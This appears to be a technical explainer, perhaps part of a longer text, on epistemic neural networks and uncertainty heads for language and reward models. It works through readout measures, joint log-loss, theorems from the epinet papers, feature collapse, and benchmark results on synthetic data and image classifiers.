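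Developers generally choose the scale by testing on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Those tests can show whether the spread is reasonable on familiar inputs, but not whether it is the right size on unfamiliar ones, where the prior network has the most influence.

### Whose ignorance the head measures

The spread in the head's scores reflects gaps in the head's training set, which may be very different from the gaps in the language model's pretraining data. Suppose developers train a reward head on a few thousand choices between answers to cooking and programming questions. A user then asks about French grammar, and the base model's pretraining data included many examples of it. The base model may answer correctly, but the head's scores may still vary widely because its training set has no comparisons between answers of that kind.

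The heads can also agree on an answer that the base model invented. A user might ask for a recipe from a region that hardly appears in the pretraining text, and the base model might make one up. If the invented recipe produces features similar to those of recipes in the head's training set, the heads will agree on a score. Their agreement would show only that the preference data cover answers with such features, not whether the base model had learned the recipe.

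Pretraining still affects the spread indirectly. If it has led the base model to represent French and English grammar questions similarly, training the head on preferences about one will also reduce the spread on the other.

On ImageNet, the base network and the epinet learned from the same photographs, so it hardly matters whether the epinet's uncertainty reflects its own training data or the base network's. For a language model it matters a great deal, even when the head is trained to predict next tokens, because the head starts with random weights. Unless its training text is as broad as the pretraining corpus, the head can be uncertain about text that the base model predicts well. To measure what pretraining left unlearned, developers would have to train the head on that corpus or a representative sample of it.

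## How predictions and uncertainty are read out

A trained head produces a separate prediction for every value of the index z. Developers have to combine these into something usable, such as a probability, an uncertainty score or a decision.

Two drawings from the rabbit-or-duck task illustrate the options. Suppose the index has only two values, both equally likely. For input A, the head gives rabbit 50% at both values. For input B, it gives rabbit 90% at one value and 10% at the other. A developer could calculate the following from these predictions:

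| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rabbit at the first z | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of rabbit at the second z | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average over z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance score | 0 | 0.32 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.37 nats |
| Chance that two labels agree | 0.50 | 0.82 |

### The average and the spread

The ordinary prediction for a label c is the average of its probabilities over z:

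p(c | x) = average over z of p(c | x, z)

This average is the marginal prediction, and it is 50/50 for both inputs. Any score that depends only on it, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities, is also the same for both. The averaging comes after the softmax. If a label has a probability of 99% at one z and 50% at the other, the average is 74.5%, but averaging the logits first would give about 91%.

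The *variance score* measures how far the predictions lie from their average:

variance score = sum over c of [ average over z of (p(c | x, z) − p(c | x))² ]

For input B, each label's probability is always 0.4 away from its average, so each label contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and the score is 0.32. The score for input A is zero.

*Information gain*, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

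H[p] = −(sum over c of p(c) ln p(c))

information gain = H[p(· | x)] − average over z of H[p(· | x, z)]

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which z was right. For input A, both terms are 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural), so the gain is zero. For input B, the first term is also 0.693 nats but the second is 0.325, so the gain is 0.368.

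The two scores performed almost identically in Osband and colleagues' experiments on BERT, but they can rank inputs differently. If a label's probability is 45% at one z and 55% at the other, the variance score and the information gain are both 0.005. If the probabilities are 90% and 100%, the variance score is still 0.005, but the information gain is 0.036, about seven times as large.

Some heads predict a number instead of a label. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) pairs an epinet with a second network that predicts the variance of the noise. The spread of the epinet's predictions represents epistemic uncertainty, and the predicted noise variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. If the predictions are normally distributed across z with variance v, and the noise has variance s², the information gain is ½ ln(1 + v/s²), or 0.35 nats when the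 two variances are equal.

For a reward model, the simplest measure of uncertainty is the variance of a response's score across values of the epistemic index z. The variance in the probability of choosing one response over another is often more useful, because some of the variance in scores may be unrelated to which response is better. Dwaracherla and colleagues' "infomax" method uses the variance in this probability to select pairs of responses for human raters.

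### Predictions for several labels

A joint prediction multiplies the labels' probabilities at each z before averaging over z. If two people label the same drawing, the chance that they agree is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for input A. For input B, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at either z, so the average is also 0.82.

The joint prediction also implies how the head's prediction should change once a label is known. For input B, the probability that both labels are rabbit is 0.41, and the probability that the first is rabbit is 0.5. If the first person sees a rabbit, the probability that the second does too is therefore 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. For input A, it stays at 0.5.

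Weighting each z in proportion to the probability it gave the observed label produces the same result. After one rabbit label for input B, the first z has nine times the weight of the second. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) calls this "online Bayesian inference", which lets a model use new labels without retraining.

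### A single z as a hypothesis

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for choosing actions under uncertainty, uses one z at a time:

draw z at random, then choose the action a with the highest f(x, z)ₐ

Here f(x, z)ₐ is the value the network predicts for action a in situation x. Suppose a player chooses between two drawings, inputs A and B, and wins if the next person labels the chosen one a rabbit. The average predicted chance of winning is 50% for both. Under Thompson sampling, the player picks B if the sampled z gives B a 90% chance, and A if it gives B only a 10% chance. The player tries B about half the time, and the results show which z was right.

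*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* extends the choice between two coins to many actions. All but one pay out half the time, and the last, unknown action either always pays or never does. With 100 actions, an agent that uses only marginal predictions would try the unknown action after 100 random choices on average. With Thompson sampling, half of the draws predict that the unknown action always pays, so the agent tries it after about two draws.

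In tasks with several steps, the agent keeps the same z for a whole episode. If it drew a new z at every step, it could set out towards a goal under one hypothesis and turn back under the next. For human preferences, Dwaracherla and colleagues draw two values of z and select the best response under each. A single z can't be used to detect uncertainty, because that requires measuring how much predictions vary across several values of z.

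### Grading a head by its joint predictions

*Joint log-loss* evaluates a trained head on several labels at once:

joint log-loss = −ln P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ)

A lower joint log-loss is better. Suppose ten people label one drawing, and nine see a rabbit. The joint log-loss is 6.93 for a head with A's predictions and 3.94 for one with B's. If only five see a rabbit, the first head's loss is still 6.93, but the second's rises to 12.04. Disagreement across z therefore lowers the joint log-loss only if the labels are correlated. The marginal log-loss is 0.69 per label for both heads in both cases.

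This example uses ten labels for the same drawing. If a tester picks ten different inputs at random, the labels may be so weakly related that the joint log-loss hardly differs from the sum of the marginal losses. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain this with a bag of M coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads. One predictor gives every toss a 50% chance of heads, regardless of earlier tosses. If a tester tosses n coins, picked at random with replacement, this predictor's joint log-loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as n³/M.

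With 1,000 coins and ten tosses, the chance that any coin is tossed twice is only about 4%. The best predictor's average advantage is roughly 0.0025 nats, out of a total loss of 6.93. High-dimensional inputs cause the same difficulty, because two random inputs are rarely similar enough for one's label to help predict the other's.

Repeating a single input ten times would also fail, because a predictor that assumed all the coins shared one unknown bias would get a perfect score but be useless for choosing between coins. Osband and colleagues solve this with *dyadic sampling*, which picks two inputs at random and then draws a batch of ten from that pair, with replacement. The batch always contains repeats, and 99.8% of the time it contains both inputs. A head therefore has to predict that labels of the same input will be related without assuming that labels of different inputs are.

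The test used logistic regression, a simple model that classifies inputs by a weighted sum of their features. With five or more dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not produce a twofold difference in loss between the ideal predictor and one that always predicted 50/50. Dyadic sampling produced that difference with batches of ten, even as the number of dimensions grew.

### Objections to the measure

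Kirsch and colleagues argue that marginal log-loss is the better measure for a model that stays fixed after training, and joint log-loss for one that keeps learning. Joint log-loss suits the second case because it equals the sum of the losses on each label in turn, with the prediction updated after each one. For two rabbit labels of input B, those losses are 0.69 and 0.20, which add up to 0.89, or −ln 0.41.

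They also object that dyadic sampling essentially tests only whether a model can update on two fixed inputs. They suggest a harder test in which the model chooses which examples to label from a pool that contains duplicates. A model with poor joint predictions may keep choosing copies of the same example, because its scores do not reflect that labeling one copy makes the others redundant.

Another of their tests compared retraining with online Bayesian inference, which reweights the predictions. It used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network to get varied predictions. When they added five highly informative examples, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while retraining raised it by 2.0. With five random examples, reweighting made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points.

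This is a poor result for dropout, but it does not show that joint log-loss would miss such a failure, because dropout's joint predictions were already hardly better than an ordinary network's in Osband and colleagues' synthetic tests. An epinet that did well under dyadic sampling and then failed to update on informative examples would be stronger evidence, but Kirsch and colleagues did not test one.

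Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could do well under dyadic sampling but badly on large batches of varied inputs. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, they add that a "cheating" predictor could exploit the exact repeats of inputs. They therefore also tested ImageNet models on randomly cropped and flipped copies, and the epinet kept its large lead. This does not answer the objection from Kirsch and colleagues, whom they do not cite, because each batch still comes from only two photographs.

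Real datasets create a further problem. ImageNet has one recorded label for each photograph, so all the copies in a batch have the same label. This favours a head that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic. For ten identical labels, B's predictions have a joint log-loss of 1.75, but a head that is certain of rabbit at one z and of duck at the other has a loss of only 0.69. If people disagreed about the drawing, the second head would be badly wrong, and this test could not detect the error. Synthetic tests avoid the problem by generating a new label for each copy.

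Some evidence also supports the measure. In Osband and colleagues' synthetic decision tasks, methods with better joint predictions made better decisions, whereas the quality of marginal predictions did not correlate significantly with results. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses the same benchmark of synthetic classification problems and calls its tasks small-scale and artificial, but considers it a useful "sanity check". However, testers usually calculate joint log-loss on familiar inputs, so, like the tests used to choose the prior scale, it is a poor guide to the spread on unfamiliar ones.

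### How many values of z to draw

An epinet's index z can take infinitely many values, so developers estimate averages over z from random draws. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation across z divided by the square root of the number of draws. For input B, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the standard error is about 0.13 with 10 draws, 0.07 with 30 and 0.013 with 1,000.

Osband and colleagues drew ten index values in each training step on BERT, where errors can average out over many steps. A user who asks one question gets a single estimate, so sampling error matters more. Small samples can also miss rare disagreement. If 1% of index values give a very different answer, ten draws will miss them all about 90% of the time, while 1,000 draws almost never will.

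For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws of z and also tried numbers from 10 to 3,000. More draws did little to improve marginal predictions, but joint log-loss was still improving beyond 1,000. This is probably because a joint prediction multiplies ten probabilities, so the few values of z that fit all ten labels can dominate the average.

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) also used 1,000 draws of z in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* and found that the sampling randomness had a negligible effect on their results. They did not retrain the models, so this finding does not cover variation between training runs.

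Infomax drew 30 times from a reward model with only ten heads, so most heads were used several times. Running each head once would have given the exact average over the ten. The more important limit is that ten heads are a small sample of the networks that training could have produced.

### From a score to a warning

Developers need a threshold to decide whether an information gain of 0.37 nats should trigger a warning to the user. They can set it using examples that the head did not train on. If only 5% of the familiar examples in this set exceed the threshold, about 5% of future familiar inputs should trigger a warning.

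Estimating how many unfamiliar inputs the threshold will catch requires a separate set of unfamiliar examples, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are unfamiliar and the threshold catches 16 of them. It will also flag about 49 of the 980 familiar questions, so only about a quarter of the warnings will be correct.

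A threshold chosen for one head may not suit another, because the maximum scores depend on the number of labels. With two labels, the variance score cannot exceed 0.5 and the information gain cannot exceed 0.69 nats. With 1,000 labels, the limits are 0.999 and 6.9 nats. More training data or a different prior scale will also shift the scores. Some tests of epinets do not use the spread. For ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the training classes, Lu and colleagues used the highest average probability instead.

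### Answers with many tokens

A language model's answer usually contains many tokens, each with its own score, so developers need a rule for combining the scores. The choice of rule can change which answer seems more uncertain. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with an information gain of 0.01 each, while another has five tokens, one with a gain of 0.37 and four with zero. The long answer has the higher total (1.0 against 0.37), but the short one has the higher average (0.074 against 0.01) and the higher maximum (0.37 against 0.01).

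Adding up the scores also counts some uncertainty twice. If two successive tokens both follow B's pattern, and the same z favours the first option each time, their separate information gains add up to 0.74 nats. The gain for the pair is only 0.51 nats, because the first token already partly reveals which z is right.

One way to avoid double counting is to score the whole answer at each z:

ln p(answer | x, z) = sum over tokens t of ln p(t | x, earlier tokens, z)

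A developer can then measure how much this total varies across z. The text is the same for every z, so the base network still needs to process it only once.

Generating a new answer for each z takes more compute, and the results are harder to interpret because the answers vary with both z and the random choice of tokens. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* warns about mixing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and this is one way it can happen. Generating several answers at each z would help separate the two, but would take even more compute.

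Disagreement may also concern wording rather than facts. "Car" might be the most likely word under one value of z and "automobile" under another, and the information gain would be as high as if the two values gave different dates. A threshold set for single labels therefore cannot be reused unchanged for written answers. Developers would have to choose the combining rule first, then set a new threshold using complete held-out answers.

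## What has been proved, and for which models

Osband and colleagues prove four theorems in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Two concern decisions based on predictions, and one compares ENNs with Bayesian neural networks. Only the fourth deals with what an epinet learns from data, and it covers a linear model, which is far simpler than any head on a language model. Working through the linear case by hand shows how a head can assign high uncertainty to one unfamiliar input but not to another.

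### Good marginal predictions can be useless

By Theorem 1, a network can make the best possible marginal predictions and still choose no better than at random. In the smallest version of the game used in the proof, two people label the same drawing as a rabbit or a duck. Both give the same label, but the network has not learned which. A player guesses each person's label and wins only if exactly one guess is right, so guessing one rabbit and one duck always wins and guessing the same animal twice always loses. A network that gives each label 50% and treats the two people's labels as independent computes a 50% chance of winning for every pair of guesses. It therefore has to pick at random, and it wins half the time.

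The general version has τ labels, with rabbit coded as 1 and duck as −1. The player chooses a sequence of guesses a and earns

r(a, y) = 1 − [(a₁y₁ + … + a_τ y_τ) / τ]²

If half the guesses are 1 and half are −1, the sum is zero and the reward is 1. Random guesses earn 1 − 1/τ on average, which is 0.9 with ten labels, so the penalty in this game is severe only when there are few labels. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on marginal loss, but it does not show how often the problem arises in practice. Its informal statement refers to a "small" marginal loss, but the loss in the game is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per label, which is the lowest achievable but not especially small.

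### Good joint predictions are enough

Theorem 2 provides the guarantee that marginal loss cannot. Let P be the joint prediction that an exact Bayesian learner would make from the same training data, and let P̂ be the network's. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the action that looks best under P̂ satisfies

expected reward ≥ best achievable expected reward − √(2 E[KL(P ‖ P̂)])

The KL divergence is the amount by which the network's expected joint log-loss exceeds the lowest achievable. Wen and colleagues give the proof, which depends mainly on Pinsker's inequality. For rewards in this range, the inequality implies that an action's expected reward differs by at most √(KL/2) between the two predictions. The network's estimate may be too high by up to that amount for the action it picks and too low by up to the same amount for the best action, so the two errors add up to at most √(2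 KL).

An excess loss of 0.005 nats therefore reduces reward by at most 0.1. An excess of 0.5 nats gives a bound of 1, which is no guarantee. In the two-person game, the independent predictions have an excess of 0.69 nats.

The excess has to be small on the inputs that a decision involves, so a head that makes excellent joint predictions on familiar questions has no guarantee on unfamiliar ones. Testers also usually can't calculate the bound on real data, because they don't know the exact Bayesian learner's loss. They can only find out which of two heads has the lower joint loss.

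### Every Bayesian network is an ENN

The first half of Theorem 3 is that an ENN can reproduce the joint predictions of any Bayesian neural network. The proof shows that some function can always turn the index z into a draw of the network's parameters.

The second half is that some ENNs have no Bayesian equivalent with the same base network. The proof uses the base network f(x) = θ·x and an ENN that adds a random constant to it:

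f(x, z) = θ·x + bz

At x = 0 the base network outputs zero for every θ, but the ENN's output varies with z, so no distribution over θ can produce that variation. The example depends on the base network, since adding a constant term to it would give the ENN a Bayesian equivalent. The theorem proves that ENNs are the broader class, but not that the additional ENNs make better predictions.

### A linear epinet that matches Bayesian inference

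Theorem 4 is about training. It assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the input's features plus Gaussian noise with variance s². The true weights are unknown, and each has a Gaussian prior with variance s₀². The epinet is linear as well:

f(x, z) = ζ·x + zᵀηx + s₀ zᵀP₀x

The first term is the base network, the second is the learnable network and the third is the prior network. P₀ is a fixed matrix with one column for each feature, and each column is a random vector of length 1. Training adjusts ζ and η to minimise the following loss, averaged over z and summed over the N examples:

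[f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − s cᵢ·z]² + λ(‖ζ‖² + ‖η‖²), with λ = s²/(N s₀²)

Each example has its own fixed random unit vector cᵢ. At a given z, the epinet in effect trains on the label yᵢ + s cᵢ·z instead of yᵢ. Across values of z, these shifts have the same variance as the noise in the labels, so the spread of f(x, z) reflects how the fit might have differed with different noise. The theorem is that the distribution of f(x, z) over z converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the dimension of the index z grows.

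The proof first averages the loss over z, which splits it into two separate problems. One determines ζ, and its solution equals the posterior mean for an index of any length. The other determines the spread, and its solution has the posterior covariance plus leftover terms, each containing the dot product of two different random unit vectors. These dot products are typically about 1/√D in size, where D is the length of the index, so the leftover terms vanish as D grows. The typical size is 0.03 with 1,000 index numbers, 0.32 with the ten used for BERT and 0.58 with the three used for Llama 2. A few lines of the printed proof omit the prior scale s₀, but restoring it doesn't change the result.

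The heads on language models depart from the theorem in every respect:

| | Theorem 4 | Heads on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the head | Linear | Networks with one or two hidden layers |
| Labels | Numbers with Gaussian noise of known variance | Classes, human choices or next tokens |
| Loss | Squared error with shifted labels | Cross-entropy, usually with unshifted labels |
| Features | The input itself | Activations of the base network, which may change during training |
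| Index | Length grows without limit | A few Gaussian numbers, or a choice among 10 or 100 heads |
| Training | Reaches the exact minimum | Stops after a limited number of steps |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, lists the Gemini Nano reward model's ensemble design as a common approach. Osband and colleagues call Theorem 4 a "sanity check" and use experiments to study larger models.

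### A worked case with two features

Suppose that the noise variance and the prior variance are both 1, and that all 99 training examples have the features (1, 0). The posterior covariance of the weights is

Σ = [ (1/s²) × (sum over i of xᵢxᵢᵀ) + (1/s₀²) × I ]⁻¹

The matrix in the brackets has 99 + 1 = 100 in the position for the first feature, 0 + 1 = 1 in the position for the second, and zeros elsewhere. Inverting it gives variances of 0.01 and 1 for the two weights. The variance of the prediction at features (a, b), leaving out the noise in the label itself, is then 0.01a² + b²:

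| Features of the input | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), as in training | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| (10, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 |

An input at (0, 1) has 100 times the variance of a training example, so almost any threshold would flag it. Along the first feature, an input has to be ten times as large as the training examples to reach the same variance. An input with no active features has zero variance, however unusual it is, because every set of weights predicts zero for it. The labels do not appear in the formula, so the variance in this model depends only on which features the training examples covered and would be the same if all the predictions were wrong.

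In the same linear example, two of the practical shortcuts distort the variance on familiar inputs but preserve the high variance that marks (0, 1) as unfamiliar. With an index of ten numbers, the variance at (1, 0) would typically differ from the correct value of 0.01 by about 45%. At (0, 1) it would still be exactly 1, because no training example involves the second feature and the prior network's column for it has length 1. Training on unshifted labels would shrink the prior network's contribution at (1, 0) to a hundredth of its original size, and nothing would replace it. The variance there would be 0.0001, a hundred times too small, but at (0, 1) it would again be 1.

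### Inputs that the base network merges

The head flags an unfamiliar input only if the base network gives it unfamiliar features. Suppose two inputs are equally unlike the training data, and the base network maps one to (0, 1) and the other to (1, 0). The first has a variance of 1, so the head flags it, but the second has a variance of 0.01, so the head treats it like a training example.

A better head could not correct this, because two inputs with the same features get the same prediction at every z. The argument does not depend on Theorem 4's assumptions. It applies to heads of any size, with any loss, and to an exact Bayesian posterior over the head's weights.

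van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this failure, known as *feature collapse*, in models that put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data. In a toy problem with two clusters of points, training squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. A point far from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

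In the proof, the collapse comes from the training objective, which contains a penalty that training can reduce by aligning the features of the training examples with one another. Language models train on different objectives, so the proof does not apply to them. A looser version of the reasoning does, because a network can learn to predict labels without preserving differences that do not affect those labels.

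A model with feature collapse can still be accurate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether the models' uncertainty scores could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random house-number image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image. One model labelled 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance.

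Their remedy is to constrain the base network so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents the network from merging distinct inputs. With this constraint, AUROC rose to 0.959 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. Some of the gain may come from differences in architecture between the constrained and unconstrained models.

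In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) trained 32 linear heads on the frozen features of image classifiers and used the heads' disagreement to pick out images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.697 with a small network that was 82% accurate and 0.845 with a stronger one that was 93.5% accurate. They conclude that the quality of the features matters, rather than whether the network preserves distances.

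Gillis and colleagues also found that heads can agree too closely even when the features are good. Two-layer heads on another frozen network had an AUROC of 0.758, which rose to 0.912 with a penalty that made the heads' internal activations less correlated. Developers can correct excessive agreement by changing the head, but fixing feature collapse would require changing the base network or giving the head another source of information.

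Both alternatives are difficult for a language model. Developers who add a head to a pretrained model usually want to leave the model unchanged, and a distance between two texts is harder to define than one between two images. In the ImageNet epinet, the prior network also received the image itself, but the learnable network received only the features. The learnable network cannot fully offset a prior network that varies among images with the same features, so some spread will remain on familiar images too.

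### Guarantees for fitted random networks

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek and colleagues (2020) train a network to imitate a fixed random network on the training inputs, and use its error at a new input as the measure of uncertainty. They prove, without assuming a linear model, that this estimate never falls below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner and that it shrinks to zero as the data grow.

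The first part follows from a general fact about prediction. If a random function is drawn from a Gaussian prior and its values at the training inputs are known, no method, including fitting a network, can predict its value at a new input with an expected squared error below the posterior variance. The guarantee therefore holds on average over random functions, and for a Bayesian learner with the same prior. With a single random network, the error at a given input could be close to zero by chance.

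The heads on language models use random networks differently. Developers train them on labels and measure disagreement across z instead of an imitation error. Even a head built by Ciosek and colleagues' method would be conservative only compared with a Bayesian learner given the same features. In the two-feature example, that learner would also assign a variance of 0.01 to a strange input at (1, 0).

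In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) study infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They prove that half the average squared imitation error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among the predictions of K + 1 separately trained networks. With a modified random target, the errors are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior centred on zero.

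In an infinitely wide network, the K outputs can share hidden layers and still be statistically independent, which is encouraging for heads on a shared base network. This holds only because the network's features do not change during training. In a small test with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues found that the gap between theory and practice narrowed as the networks got wider. They leave open what happens at finite width, where features do change. BERT's epinet has hidden layers of only 50 units, and BERT's own features change as well.

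### How many heads a guarantee requires

Theorem 4 needs an infinitely long index, but more recent work on *linear bandits* gives finite numbers. In a linear bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. *Ensemble sampling* approximates Thompson sampling by drawing a random member of an ensemble for each choice.

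*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first useful guarantee for T choices, with an ensemble of order d log T. Earlier results required an ensemble that grew in proportion to T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept the ensemble at order d log T and lowered the regret bound to order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the bound for Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) cut the required size to order d log d + d log log T, close to a known barrier of order d.

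Language models appear to use far fewer heads than these orders call for, although the orders leave out constant factors. The Gemma reward model has 3,584 features and 100 trained heads. If those heads were linear, their weights could differ in at most 99 independent directions, and all the heads would agree exactly in at least 3,485 others. An input that differed from the training data only in those 3,485 directions would not increase the heads' disagreement.

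Bandit theorems have to cover such worst cases, but these may be rare in practice, because a random direction would usually overlap with some of the 99. Worst cases apparently did not dominate on Gemini Nano, where the benefit of more heads levelled off at around ten. Real heads also have hidden layers, so the count of directions does not apply to them exactly.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves that the regret of Thompson sampling when learning from human preferences grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the average loss per comparison to a tenth. The proof assumes that the class of functions the agent considers contains the true one, and that the agent draws from the exact posterior. The bound does not cover an ensemble of 10 or 100 heads, because its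 draws are only approximate. Wen and colleagues derive a regret bound for an approximate form of Thompson sampling, but it applies to multi-armed bandits rather than to preferences between a language model's responses.

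## Tests on synthetic data, images and a live recommender

No theorem covers a nonlinear epinet trained on class labels, so researchers have to test its predictions by experiment. This is difficult with language models because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a piece of text, and training a hundred large models for comparison would cost too much. The tests in this section instead use synthetic data, which come from a known process; image classifiers, which are small enough to train by the hundred; and a live recommender, which records how real people respond to its choices.

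### Problems generated by random networks

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed, a software package that generates classification problems. It labels inputs using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and fixed random weights. Each input is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, from which the network computes two logits. The software divides the logits by a temperature, applies the softmax and draws a label from the resulting probabilities. A temperature of 0.01 makes the labels nearly deterministic, while 0.5 makes them much noisier.

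Because the testers know these probabilities, they can draw unlimited new test data. They can also subtract the loss of a predictor that uses the generating network itself, which leaves only the excess loss due to imperfect learning. Even an exact Bayesian learner would have some excess loss, because its training data are limited.

The first comparison used two-dimensional inputs and training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples. It did not include the epinet. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods and measured their excess loss on single labels and on batches of ten:

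| Method | Accuracy | Excess marginal loss | Excess joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop (a bell curve for each weight) | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (computes the weights from a random index) | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
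| Stochastic-gradient MCMC (a random walk through weight settings) | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The marginal scores are almost the same. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint excess is roughly ten times its marginal excess. The ordinary ensemble does hardly any better, so the disagreement among its members contains almost no useful information about how the labels are related. Prior functions reduce the joint excess by a quarter. The MCMC method has the best score but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

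In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues added the epinet and extended the inputs to 10 and 100 dimensions, for 180 problems in total. The epinet had two hidden layers of 15 units and an index of eight numbers, and they trained it together with a base network like the single network in the table. With two-dimensional inputs, the base network has 2,802 parameters and the epinet adds 1,867, including its fixed prior, while an ensemble of 100 networks has 280,200. The marginal scores were again similar, but the epinet's joint predictions were much better than those of the 100-network ensemble.

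Ordinary ensembles do poorly on these problems at any size, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. In the first comparison, adding members beyond ten made no measurable difference. The ensemble with prior functions is a stronger baseline, and the epinet's main advantage over it is using far less computation.

The test conditions also favoured the epinet. Its prior is made of small random networks, and random networks generated the labels, so the prior suited the problems unusually well. Osband and colleagues roughly adjusted the prior's scale to the amount of data and noise in each problem, whereas developers with real data would have to estimate the noise. The researchers did not retune the rival methods, whose settings came from the earlier work on the testbed.

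### A hundred image classifiers for comparison

ImageNet is a realistic task with 1,000 classes, but its generating process is unknown. Osband and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers. They froze each one and trained an epinet on top, with an index of 30 numbers and one hidden layer of 50 units. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its epinet has about 1.6 million trained parameters, roughly 6% of the ResNet's 25.6 million. For comparison, they built ensembles of up to 100 separately trained ResNet-50s.

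Adding an epinet barely changed the classification error or the marginal log-loss. A larger ResNet was a better use of parameters than an ensemble for improving those two measures. But a ResNet with an epinet made better joint predictions than the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters than two ResNet-50s.

Osband and colleagues plot the results without a table of values. They mark the marginal log-loss axis from 0.80 to 0.90 nats and the joint log-loss axis at 4, 5 and 7 nats. A plain ResNet treats the ten labels in a batch as independent, so its joint loss is ten times its marginal loss, or about 8 to 9 nats. A head with the same marginal predictions that treated all its uncertainty as epistemic would incur the marginal loss only once for each of the two photographs in the batch, for a total of about 1.6 to 1.8 nats.

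The gap of more than 6 nats shows how large the advantage from ImageNet's repeated labels can be. Osband and colleagues also found that dividing the logits by a number below 1 after training improved the epinet's results, most of all its joint log-loss. This scaling makes the prediction at each z more confident, so some of the improvement may come from the repeated labels rather than from a better estimate of what the network has yet to learn.

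Osband and colleagues tuned four other single-model methods for joint log-loss, and none matched the epinet. The best of them, a "heteroscedastic" classifier, came close to the ensemble of 100. This classifier adds random noise to the logits in an amount that depends on the input, and they point out that its formula is a particular form of epinet. But its designers meant the noise to represent errors in the labels, which are aleatoric. Its good result is therefore a further reason to doubt that joint log-loss on ImageNet cleanly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

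The epinet had a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of much smaller photographs. Those tests used the same procedure with smaller ResNets, so they share the problem of repeated labels.

### An independent test on a transformer

Mühlematter and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich and the Swiss research institute Agroscope, compared an epinet with their own LoRA-Ensemble. Their base network was a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It has 768 features, the same number as BERT. They trained each method five times on CIFAR-100, with 16 members in each ensemble, and report these averages:

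| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Marginal log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 0.370 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 0.286 |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 | 1.016 | 0.323 |
| Ensemble of full networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 0.284 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 0.253 |

*Calibration error* is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 80% of them, the gap for that group is 0.10. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Lower values are better on both measures.

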